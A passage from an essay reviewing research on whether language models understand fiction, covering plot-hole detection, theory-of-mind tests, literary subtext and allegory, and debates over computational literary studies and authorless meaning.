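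Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so even the 2026 scores probably understate what the best models can do now. Models scored much higher in 2026 than in 2024 on ordinary questions about plot, but in mid-2026 they were still weak on the order and duration of events.

### Finding plot holes

Someone who follows a story should notice when it contradicts itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define one kind of plot hole, the continuity error, with a simple rule. If F is the set of statements that are true in a story and φ is one of them, then φ is a continuity error if

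F without φ ⇒ not φ

The rest of the story implies that φ is false, although the reader also has to add some general knowledge, for example that cheeseburgers contain meat.

To make stories with known errors, the researchers had a language model pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For instance, if a miller had only one eye in the first act, tears might fill both his eyes in the third. People checked the resulting stories and kept 207 of about 300. The researchers added 207 unaltered stories for comparison.

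Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether a story had an error 76% of the time, the same as a group of nine English undergraduates. Guessing would give 50%. These stories averaged 731 words. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model, o1, scored 61%, and most of the others were close to guessing. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

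The models and people scored equally well, but their mistakes are more informative. People mostly overlooked details, while the models often saw errors that weren't there, because they took a character's bluff for an inconsistency, miscounted who was still alive or objected to magic in a fairy tale. Two equally accurate readers can therefore differ greatly in how well they follow a story.

Length makes the task harder partly because any sentence might contradict any other. A story of 250 sentences has 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 pairs of sentences, and a novel of 7,000 sentences has about 24.5 million. An up-to-date situation model makes it unnecessary to compare every pair, since each new sentence only has to fit the current state of the story. Professional novelists also contradict themselves. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in the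 leg in another.

Models also introduce contradictions when they write. Ahuja and colleagues' best detector flagged 31% of a set of fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them, but it makes many mistakes, so these percentages are rough. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary clearly gets this wrong. It keeps the sleep and the chase but leaves out the waking that links them, so the dragon gives chase while asleep. For longer stories, *Lost in Stories* (2026) has a model pull out the passages most likely to conflict, compare them in pairs and quote the evidence for each contradiction, so that a person can check whether it is real.

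### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

De Langis and colleagues tested whether models detect contradictions internally without reporting them. They used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from psychology experiments. The stories in each pair differ only in one passage, which makes a later sentence either sensible or incoherent. In one incoherent version, for example, Mary is described as a vegetarian and then orders a cheeseburger.

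The researchers trained probes to tell the coherent stories from the incoherent ones. They applied the probes just after the critical sentence and again at the end of the story. Separately, they asked the models to rate how coherent each story was, from 1 to 7:

| Model | Probe after the critical sentence | Probe at the end | Average rating, coherent | Average rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
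| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Every model responded internally to the contradiction when it occurred, but most then rated the two versions almost alike. The last two models reason before they answer, but this did not reliably help. Qwen3 sometimes flagged harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walk.

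De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust way of monitoring coherence. But their comparison favours the probes a little over the ratings. The researchers trained the probes on labelled examples and applied them at the relevant sentence, while the models had to find the problem themselves. The probes may also have detected surprise, and good stories contain many surprising events that contradict nothing. People might also give a story with one lapse 6 out of 7, but the study compared the models with people's reading times, not their ratings.

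The models responded more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait, such as Mary's vegetarianism. People took about equally long to read both kinds of sentence. General knowledge is enough to see that the jeans are wrong, but a reader can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. So the models may have relied too much on what usually happens, as SAM did. This is a hypothesis to test on stronger models, since the study used only 10 stories of one kind and 15 of the other, and no model larger than 72 billion parameters.

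People miss some contradictions in stories too, so missing one is not always a sign of poor understanding. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses very short Dutch stories designed to fool human readers. A word such as "again" or "too" refers back to something that never happened, but a distracting detail earlier in the story makes it seem as if it had. If the same stories fool both models and people, the mistake may come from a reasonable shortcut in reading.

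### Which skills the tests leave out

Most of this evidence concerns what happens in a story, which is only part of what a reader follows. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) compared 78 existing tests with a list of 50 narrative tasks they drew from literary theory. They estimated that the tests covered only about 27% of the tasks well. Other researchers could not obtain the data for half of the tests. Of the other 39, 19 dealt with the content of the story, such as its characters and plot, and only two with who tells it and how. Almost no tests covered style, narrative perspective, or how an author creates suspense by withholding information.

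Tests specifically about events were missing too, though *STAGE* has since partly filled that gap. All but two of the usable tests were designed as if each question had a single correct answer. This is reasonable for "Who inherited the house?" but not for "Why did she refuse it?", where good readers can disagree.

*LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses chapters from literary works. Annotators labelled each event by whether it moves the plot forward, elaborates on it or pauses it. In the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the White Rabbit running past moves the plot forward, while Alice wondering about the use of a book without pictures pauses it. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 0.45 out of 1 at assigning these roles, even though the researchers had already marked the events. But the annotators' agreement with one another, on a different measure, was only 0.49 before they settled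 their disagreements. Because people agreed so little, we cannot tell from a low score whether a model failed to follow the story or read the chapter in another defensible way.

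## Can language models grasp what a literary text implies?

A reader can follow every event of Nadia's evening and still mistake "unforgettable" for praise. Fiction depends heavily on things the words leave out or contradict, such as why a character lied or whether to trust the narrator.

These cases matter to the dispute about understanding because the intended meaning differs from the conventional one. A program that had learned only how words are usually used would misread them, just as it would misread Nadia's remark.

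### What characters believe

Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, and the scene makes sense only to readers who keep his belief separate from what they know. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions "theory of mind". They often test it with false-belief stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved such stories about as well as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the answer that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket.

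Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details so that the old answers became wrong. GPT-3.5 kept giving them:

| Change to the story | Probability of the old, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|
| Popcorn: the bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn: Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Popcorn: a friend she believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
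| Popcorn: Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat: the containers are see-through | 94% |
| Cat: it sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat: Mark phones John to say he will move it | 97% |
| Cat: the question is what Mark thinks, not John | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The comparison assumes that anyone with a theory of mind would pass. But Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave alterations of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of them. One such failure is therefore weak evidence that a reader doesn't grasp beliefs. GPT-3.5's failure on all eight, including the question about Mark,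 who moved the cat himself, is stronger evidence.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed the transparent-bag story because they missed the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container can tell what is in it. Some of the mistakes may therefore not have been about beliefs.

Newer models avoid most of these errors. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of the alterations and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reasoned before answering. On five of the alterations, including the transparent bag, the four models together scored 91%. On the other two, the see-through containers and the change from "in" to "on", they scored only 6%. In one of these stories, Adu leaves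 a flower on a chest and Lin moves it while he is out. Claude classified the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain sight when he came back.

The researchers suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the room, but the wording of the stories may be a simpler explanation. Ullman's cat stories state that John "doesn't know what happened" while he was away, which could lead anyone to give the familiar answer. De Haan and colleagues tested only models, so we cannot tell how many people would make the same mistake.

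In an experiment reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect on an unaltered test. It consistently gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character should believe an object was. It showed no "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know where the object really is to let this affect their prediction. According to Strachan and colleagues, such results may be less impressive than they seem, because people find these stories hard due to having to set their own view aside, and a model may not have one.

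Models still do worse than people on harder tests with more characters and longer chains of events, according to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026). But their scores rose substantially when a separate program recorded who was where for them. These tests may therefore mostly measure how well a model tracks events, and only partly how well it reasons about beliefs.

### Hints, irony and tactless remarks

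Strachan and colleagues also compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 250 people on a wider set of tests. The tests included hints, such as someone near a closed window remarking that it is a bit hot, and "strange stories" about things like lies and bluffs. Most of the tests were public, so the researchers wrote new items with the same logic. GPT-4 did slightly better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and scored about the same on the new items as on the old ones.

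GPT-4 did clearly worse on faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it answered that the story did not make this clear. It lost the mark because the expected answer is no.

GPT-4's answer was strictly correct, since the story never states what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 chose the expected answer every time. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Such caution is a handicap in reading fiction, where readers often have to draw conclusions that no sentence proves, such as that Nadia is being ironic.

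Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It beat people on the faux pas test, with a nearly perfect score, but only because every story in it contained a faux pas. When the researchers wrote versions in which nothing suggested that the speaker had blundered, Llama 2 still reported an offensive remark in all of them. People did so 19% of the time and GPT-4 15%. A test of irony or tact therefore needs plenty of examples in which people mean what they say.

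By January 2026 the strange stories had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. GPT-5 answered and explained all of them correctly. Claude and Grok 3 mini both misinterpreted a story in which a boy cleaning the kitchen spills a packet of flour everywhere. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had not noticed the mess.

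### Stories that critics had never discussed

These test items are a few sentences long, and each has one hidden point. For real fiction, the most useful evidence comes from Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*. They asked nine skilled writers for short stories that had never appeared online and received 25. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarised the stories, except for two that Claude refused because of their content. The writers then rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4:

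| Model | Top mark for accuracy | Top mark for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude 2.1 | 30% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 20% |

A summary received the top mark for interpretation if it touched on some of the themes, feelings or ideas the writer had hoped to communicate. This comes close to recovering the author's intent, which is what Bender and Koller mean by understanding. GPT-4, whose training was not limited to text, received the top mark for more than half the stories. One writer said a summary had found things "even I—the writer—hadn't done". But the mark was fairly generous, since summaries that received it still contained, on average, 1.2 interpretations the writer considered unsupported.

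Seven of the writers marked individual errors in the summaries. They found 104 unsupported interpretations, 70 of them by Llama 2, and 104 misstatements about the stories. The most common misstatements concerned what characters did (39) and how they felt (23), and many came from missing an implication. One narrator on a mountain top says, "The cold settled into me," meaning that he or she died there, but in one summary the narrator decides to stay at the summit. In another story, the narrator notices that a man called Arkady "looked nice" and feels warm in the cheeks. Claude missed the attraction and described a more conventional relationship.

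Ten of the stories had unreliable narrators, and all three models did worse on these. GPT-4's average mark fell from 3.45 to 3.28 and Claude's from 3.29 to 2.89, but these differences are small for a sample of ten stories.

The three models are now long out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. No people summarised the stories for comparison, so we do not know how often a careful human reader would have satisfied the writers. The study also gives reason for caution about using models as markers, as later research often does. Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top mark for interpretation, while the writers gave it to 39%.

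### Three readings of one narrator

One of the unreliable narrators shows what a grader looks for. Early in the story he calls himself practical and says that he tries to be logical, then adds that this isn't exactly what he means. The two kinds of people in the world, he explains, are himself and his brother Jack. Later he says that he wants a "small, normal life", and he meets a girl. He thinks she is just like him, and mentions that she loves travelling. Here are three possible responses:

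| Response | What it says | What a grader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A man who wants a small, normal life meets a girl who loves travelling and who he thinks is like him. | It is accurate, but it repeats his opinion of her without asking whether he is right. |
| Stock interpretation | Two people find in each other the simple life they have both been longing for. | It would suit hundreds of love stories, and nothing in this one shows that she wants a simple life. |
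| Reading based on detail | Loving travel is odd evidence that she resembles a man who wants a small life. He also withdraws his description of himself as soon as he gives it. He may be wrong about both of them. | It rests on particular words, so another reader can check it or cite other passages against it. |

GPT-4 gave the stock interpretation that the two share "a desire for a simple life", although the only evidence for this comes from a narrator the writer did not mean us to trust. A system can produce such a sentence from general knowledge of love stories, but the third response requires it to notice that two statements in this story fit together badly and to attribute the mismatch to the narrator.

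### Metaphor and allegory

One of the unpublished pieces reworks the common metaphor of mental illness as something that invades a house. The writer, who has bipolar disorder, objects that the illness and the house are one structure and that she has always lived in its holes and cracks. Subbiah and colleagues count Claude 2.1's explanation of this among the best interpretations in the study. But the piece seems to argue the point openly, which makes it much easier to interpret than a metaphor left unexplained.

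Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested hidden meanings on a larger scale. *Animal Farm* criticises Stalin's rule without mentioning Stalin, and the researchers had an AI system write stories that alluded to 27 historical events in the same indirect way. They then asked six models to interpret the stories, sometimes in the role of a literary critic and sometimes as a historian looking for historical connections. In some trials they added an invented author's name that suited the event, such as a typical Indian name for an event in India. These are some of the results, as the percentage of interpretations that identified the event:

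| Model | As a critic | As a critic, with an author's name | As a historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 34.1 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 8.9 | 48.9 |

The models evidently found many more allegories when they were told there was one to find. GPT-5 could identify the event in 93% of cases, so when it missed the event as a critic, the usual reason was probably that it wasn't looking for one. That is a weakness in a reader, since people reading a novel aren't told to look for a historical event. But a critic who reads a story about a tyrannical owl as being about tyranny in general has not obviously misread it.

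The effect of the author's name does not count against the models, because people also use what they know about an author to decide what a book alludes to. The test is also limited because its stories were not meant to be subtle and no people took the test as a comparison.

### Pace and emphasis

An author can also imply that something matters by slowing the story down for it. In LitVISTA, the January 2026 test, models must decide whether each event in a chapter advances the plot, elaborates on it or pauses it, and link every elaboration or pause to the event it belongs to. A memory may elaborate on something that happened thousands of characters earlier in the text. The best of 27 model versions, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on, scored 0.49 out of 1 for identifying the events' roles and 0.56 for linking them, which Lu and colleagues combine into an overall score of 0.52.

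These scores probably do not measure reading alone. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's score for links rose from 0.05 to 0.68, while its score for roles fell from 0.30 to 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and generally stronger model than Sonnet 4, scored only 0.37 overall. Such erratic results suggest that much depends on how a model interprets unfamiliar instructions. Graduate students in language technology, not literary scholars, labelled the chapters, and the labels record the reading they finally settled on. Before that, they had agreed much more about the links (0.76) than about the roles.

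### When good readers disagree

A test of interpretation may have no answer key if trained readers cannot agree on what a passage means. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) bases its answer key on well-graded essays by literature students at the University of Texas, which it turns into 1,331 multiple-choice questions, for example about what purpose a metaphor serves. The students learn close reading, the detailed study of how a passage's language creates its meaning, as a series of steps. They paraphrase the passage, observe its style, put it in context, connect the style with the context, and only then argue for an interpretation.

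Models from 2024 and earlier answered between 49.7% and 69.7% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers say that the models trailed experienced human readers on 10 of the 11 kinds of question, but this is true only if we compare the best model on each kind with the best of three readers on that kind. The three readers averaged 65.6%, below the best model, and their average beat the best model on only three kinds of question. Individually, they scored between 61.5% and 74.7%.

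This spread is unsurprising, because the correct answer to each question is what one student wrote. Another language model wrote most of the wrong options, which were meant to be less convincing. The course instructor checked that less reasonable alternatives were possible, but a reader with a different, defensible view could still be marked wrong.

In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) propose judging how well a reader supports an interpretation, whether or not the judges share it. In their example, from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city of the Book of Revelation. But the streets are ordinary, without the biblical city's gold and precious stones. One reader might connect the image with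 her failing health and approaching death, while another might find it gently comic that she inspects heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen, and both could be right.

The proposal separates three questions that a single mark would combine. Graders first look for plain errors, such as an invented quotation. They then ask how well the evidence supports the reading and whether the reading deals with the alternatives. Finally, they say how plausible they find it, and they may disagree about this without any of them being wrong. GPT-4's claim about the simple life would do badly on the second question even if the grader found it appealing.

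This is a sensible way to mark an essay, but it needs scholars who know the works, and their time is expensive. It also remains a proposal. Hershcovich and colleagues say researchers still have to find out whether scholars agree about the quality of readings they don't accept. The method doesn't settle whether the author's intention should decide between two well-supported readings, an old dispute in literary theory.

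### Repeating the critics

A model that writes well about Blixen may be repeating what scholars have written about her. *SAGE* (2026) bears on this objection because it had a language model score the literary qualities of various works twice, once from the text without the title or author, and once from the title and author without the text. The two sets of scores differed by at most 0.05 in every category, on what a later *SAGE* (2026) paper describes as a scale from 1 to 5.

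This agreement does not show that the method would also work for books without an established reputation, although the first paper treats it as an advantage for that reason. As the paper notes, the model may have recognised famous works from their style, so it could have relied on critics both times. The scores might also agree because the critics were right and the model detected the same qualities in the text. To separate these explanations, researchers need works that critics have not discussed.

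Subbiah and colleagues used unpublished stories and checked that they were unfamiliar by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. A small version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, so it could nearly always predict the next token. On the unpublished stories, its perplexity was between 9.2 and 21.6. The good interpretations in that study therefore cannot have come from published criticism of those stories, though they could have come from criticism of similar ones, as the stock interpretations probably did.

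Follow-up questions can help to tell the difference. Hershcovich and colleagues suggest having experts challenge a model's reading and watch how it responds. An expert might point to a later scene that counts against the reading, or insist that the reading is wrong without giving a reason. A good reader would reconsider after the first challenge but not the second.

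## Can word statistics, or a text without an author, carry literary meaning?

Some literary scholars use programs to count words in thousands of novels, and others deny that the counts can teach us anything worth knowing about literature. They also disagree about whether a text can mean anything if nobody meant anything by it. That question is decades older than language models, but it now applies to poems that people actually read.

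### Men and women in 104,000 books

In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) studied how writers described men and women in 104,000 works of fiction. Most of the books date from 1780 to 2007 and came from university libraries. They used an NLP pipeline called BookNLP because there were too many books for anyone to read.

BookNLP finds characters' names and groups those that refer to the same person, such as "Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth Bennet". It infers each character's gender from names and titles such as "Mr" and "Lady". It then collects words grammatically linked to the character, such as adjectives, verbs for what the character does, and nouns for what the character has, as in "her spirits". It misses anyone known only by a description such as "the footman", and it may wrongly treat Pip and Philip Pirrip as two people. About 95% of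 the characters it labelled as women were women, and it found about 83% of the women. The researchers left out first-person narrators because "I" does not indicate gender.

Simple counting unexpectedly showed that the share of descriptive words used for women fell from the middle of the nineteenth century until the 1960s. Women also wrote about half of the fiction titles in 1850 but only about a quarter in 1950. To check whether library purchasing had caused this, the researchers sampled four years of *Publishers Weekly*, a trade magazine that listed many books the libraries never bought. The decline in women's authorship there was, if anything, steeper.

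They then tested how differently writers described the two sexes. They took 800 men and 800 women at a time, removed names and words such as "girlhood" and "husband", and trained a classifier to guess each character's gender from the remaining words. Like a linear probe, the classifier adds up weights, here one for each word. Suppose "heart" has a weight of 0.9 and "smiled" a weight of 0.4, with positive numbers pointing to a woman. A character with only these two words scores 1.3, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

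1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)) ≈ 0.79

The classifiers had only about 54 words for a typical character. They predicted gender correctly about 76% of the time for the mid-nineteenth century and about 66% for the early twenty-first, compared with 50% by chance. Underwood and colleagues concluded that gender had come to shape characters less, even though women's share of fiction had shrunk for much of that time. The words associated with each gender also changed. Nineteenth-century writers used "heart" and "mind" more for women. In mid-twentieth-century fiction, women smiled and laughed, while men grinned, chuckled and put things in their pockets.

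### Counts as evidence

This study relied on human judgment throughout. The researchers sorted characters into two genders because most public descriptions in the period did so. They admitted that removing "husband" and "wife" was debatable, since having a wife is a sign of sexuality as well as gender. They also had to judge whether a fall from 76% to 66% was large. "Mathematics won't in itself give us an answer," they wrote, so they trained other classifiers to predict the author's gender from the same kind of evidence. These classifiers were right only about 57% of the time, which made the figures for characters look substantial.

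The explanations came from other scholars. Nancy Armstrong had argued that early novels treated emotional depth as a female domain, which fits the counts for "heart". Gaye Tuchman and Nina Fortin had suggested that men took up novel-writing as its status rose, while other intellectual careers opened to women. The counts are consistent with this but do not prove it.

BookNLP does not understand Elizabeth Bennet, and the study does not require it to. The man in Searle's room could count how often one Chinese character appears next to another, and a reader of Chinese might learn something from the counts. This use of a computer requires only what Searle called weak AI, to which he had no objection, so critics of word counting need a different argument from his.

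### Da's case against computational literary studies

Underwood (2020), in *Critical Response II. The Theoretical Divide Driving Debates about Computation*, observes that many critics have followed the literary theorist Stanley Fish in holding that numbers cannot produce humanistic meaning. Nan Z. Da (2019), then at the University of Notre Dame, attacked the statistics instead in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*. Da examined fourteen publications and argued that their sound results were obvious and that "what is not obvious is not robust".

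Da's targets included a model by Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So that separated stream-of-consciousness passages from realist ones. The most distinctive of its thirteen features was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. "The soup was cold and the waiter was slow" has nine words, seven of them different, so its ratio is about 0.78. When Da removed very common words, such as "the" and "was", and recalculated the ratio, its strong association with stream of consciousness disappeared.

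Long and So replied in Critical Inquiry's *Computational Literary Studies* (2019), an online forum about Da's article. They said the ratio without common words was a separate feature, which they had included and found of little use. They also said the thirteen features worked together, and compared Da to someone who fiddles with one piano key and declares the whole instrument out of tune. Da answered that most of the sound came from that key. To settle this, someone would have to change the feature, retrain the whole model and measure how much accuracy it lost. Da had not done that, and said in the forum that she needed more time to rerun the alternatives.

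Her criticism of another model, which separated English-language haiku from other poems, is more convincing. She gave it translated Chinese couplets and Japanese poems from before haiku existed, and it misclassified them as haiku. Long and So objected that this ignored the history of the English haiku. But the test shows that the model relied on shortness and typical vocabulary, much as BERT relied on words like "not" to judge arguments. This matters more if somebody claims that the program can recognise a haiku than if it only has to sort poems like those it was trained on.

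Da also made mistakes. She accused Underwood of failing to match detective novels with other books of the same date, but conceded in the forum that he had. The literary scholar Andrew Piper pointed out that she gave no clear reason for choosing those fourteen publications, so even fourteen failures would be weak evidence about the field. Schmidt (2019), in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique*, called her article "a magic trick" that relied on inattentive or ignorant readers.

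Finding errors in several studies also does not show that the method cannot work. Jannidis, in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, takes Da's central claim to be that quantitative methods cannot produce any useful insight into literary texts. The gender study is a good counterexample. The shrinking share of description given to women appeared in two differently assembled collections, so the finding is robust. It was also not obvious, since scholars had noticed parts of women's decline as authors but had not described it as one long trend.

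Da could say that this is history, not interpretation. In the forum she went further, calling results that confirm or overturn existing knowledge "tautological at best, merely superficial at worst". The literary scholar Katherine Bode objected that this leaves "no" as the only possible answer to whether counting is worthwhile. If no result could count in a method's favour, checking the statistics was irrelevant.

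Mark Algee-Hewitt, who directs the Stanford Literary Lab, described how counting had helped him interpret a single work. In 2010 he gave a talk on James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*, using only close readings, and the audience mostly liked it. Six months later he gave it again with a graph showing that his readings rested on a pattern of repeated language. Some listeners said he was undermining the whole field, although his interpretation had not changed. A critic still had to show how the repetition affects a reader. *Unjust Readings*, a later reply to Da, argues that critics should explain how they get from such patterns to their effects on readers.

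By 2023 Bode thought the debate was "stuck". She suggested that both sides assumed computation is separate from literature, a view that is harder to maintain when a program writes the poem.

### The poem on the beach

Suppose a woman called Marta asks a language model for a poem about her father, who has just died. She mentions that his coat is still by the door. The poem ends:

*The coat still keeps the shape of going out.*
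*The house is quiet, and the hook is full.*

Marta cries at the last line, which she takes to mean that nobody else can have his place. Whether the line means this, or anything, depends on whether a text can have meaning without an author, a question the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels raised in their 1982 essay "Against Theory".

Knapp and Michaels imagine someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" written in the sand. The walker seems able to read it without thinking about who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. Perhaps the sea is alive, or perhaps the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels argue that if the marks are an accident, they only resemble words, and that the walker had been assuming an author all along. They conclude that a text's meaning "is simply identical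 to the author's intended meaning" (quoted in Katz 2023, *Presence in Language Learning Models*).

As Katz points out, it follows that ChatGPT's texts are not really texts, and that people who find meaning in them are under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant one. On this view, Marta has cried over something that only looks like a poem. Knapp and Michaels would change their verdict if there turned out to be an author, as there is in their story when scientists climb out of a submarine, delighted that their experiment has worked. But Marta did not know what the last line would be, and the model's developers had never heard of her father, so none of them meant "the hook is full".

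Katz looks for a weaker kind of intention. The critic Paul de Man compared a text, which is made for reading, to a chair, which is made for sitting. The developers built the model to produce text for people to read, and in this sense there is an intention behind Marta's poem, but that intention is too general to determine what "full" means.

Knapp and Michaels also have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose Marta's brother thinks the line is about a fishing hook. The coat and the house show that he has misread it. But if the marks are not words, there is nothing for him to misread, unless we adopt Hattiangadi and Schoubye's pretence that a competent speaker wrote them.

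### Reading without the author

An older school of criticism would judge a text without asking what anyone intended. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. In their view, critics can't settle whether T. S. Eliot's mermaids allude to John Donne's by writing to Eliot, and must look instead at the poem and the public language it uses. By this method, Marta has a much better case than her brother.

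Wimsatt and Beardsley still assumed that a poem's words "come out of a head, not out of a hat". Beardsley went further in 1970 and argued that texts without an author, including computer poems, can have a meaning. He and Wimsatt had also warned against confusing a poem with its effects, so Marta's tears do not show that the poem is good or that she has understood it.

In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes described a text as a space where many earlier writings mix, none of them original, and said that its unity lies in the reader. The mixing he described is a fair account of how a language model's poem comes about. Fenoglio reaches a similar conclusion from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that the receiver completes a communication, whatever was going on in the sender. Both views allow Marta's poem to have a meaning, but neither explains by itself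 why her brother is wrong, since he is a reader and a receiver too. To explain that, we need the shared rules of English, which neither Marta nor her brother made up.

### What literary scholars made of language models

In June 2023 the journal returned to the beach example in a forum, Critical Inquiry's *Again Theory* (2023), whose subtitle refers to "the Time of Stochastic Parrots". Hannes Bajohr's contribution is called "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". Katz thought that starting from Knapp and Michaels limited the discussion to what kind of intention, if any, lies behind a machine's text, and preferred the approach of another contributor, Ted Underwood, who was first author on the gender study.

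In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), Underwood argues that language models vindicate twentieth-century cultural theory. Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished the shared system of a language from what individuals say in it. Michel Foucault held that systems of discourse determine what kinds of speaker can say what. On such views, meaning is largely collective. Underwood finds it ironic that scholars trained on Foucault now side with *Stochastic Parrots*, which ties meaning to what individuals want to communicate. He had already objected in *Latent spaces of culture* (2021) that historians of culture do not generally reduce meaning to intentional communication.

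On this account, "the hook is full" works because generations of mourners have written about empty chairs and unworn clothes. That is plausible, but the success of language models is weaker evidence for a theory of meaning than Underwood suggests. It shows that the patterns in a language are enough to produce fluent new text. Searle's argument already assumes fluent text, and Knapp and Michaels imagine a wave that produces perfect Wordsworth. Someone who ties meaning to intention can add that the shared system is made of sentences people wrote because they had something to say.

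Underwood himself qualifies this view. If authors were as dead as Barthes claimed, he argues, predicting the next word should have been enough. In practice, developers needed instruction tuning to make ChatGPT distinguish its own words from the user's. He compares this to Foucault's "author-function", the role of author that readers and institutions construct around a text.

In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby attacks what he calls "remainder humanism", the habit of defining human beings by whatever machines cannot yet do. According to the notes in *Book Summaries*, he finds this habit in Noam Chomsky's criticism of language models and in *Stochastic Parrots*. He says that neither can explain how supposedly meaningless programs amplify harmful speech or shape culture. But Bender can explain this by saying that readers supply the meaning, and that what they then feel and do is real.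 The same explanation is enough to account for Marta's grief. Weatherby's objection is more effective against critics who name something new that models lack each time a model improves. In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, Perlow reports that his poet friends now concede that models can write poems but insist that they lack "style", "emotion", "creativity, or something".

### What a model takes from novels

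Knapp and Michaels argue that either somebody meant the marks or they are an accident. A model's poem fits neither description. The wave would have left the same marks even if Wordsworth had never lived, but a model would write a different poem if people had written differently about grief.

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, measured this kind of dependence. (So is the same scholar whose haiku model Da had criticised.) They trained two copies of BERT on two billion words each. One copy received only Wikipedia, while a quarter of the other's text came from popular novels. They then hid words in passages that neither copy had seen and compared the guesses:

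| Test passages | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% correct | 63% correct |
| Novels | 54% correct | 66% correct |

Training on fiction roughly doubled, on average, the probability the model gave to the right word in the novels. Even on Wikipedia, the copy trained on novels was better at predicting about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could", though worse at some proper names, such as "Michelle". A name can introduce someone new, but "she" usually refers to a person already in the text, so Roland and So infer that training on fiction improved how the model handles people who persist through a passage.

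Roland and So also looked for the passages from novels that had become most predictable, taking one from each of fifty novelists. Every passage contained more than one character, and many depended on someone working out what someone else wanted. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and can tell he wants to argue. They conclude that BERT has no intentions of its own, but its output can be "a more-or-less successful synthesis of human intentions".

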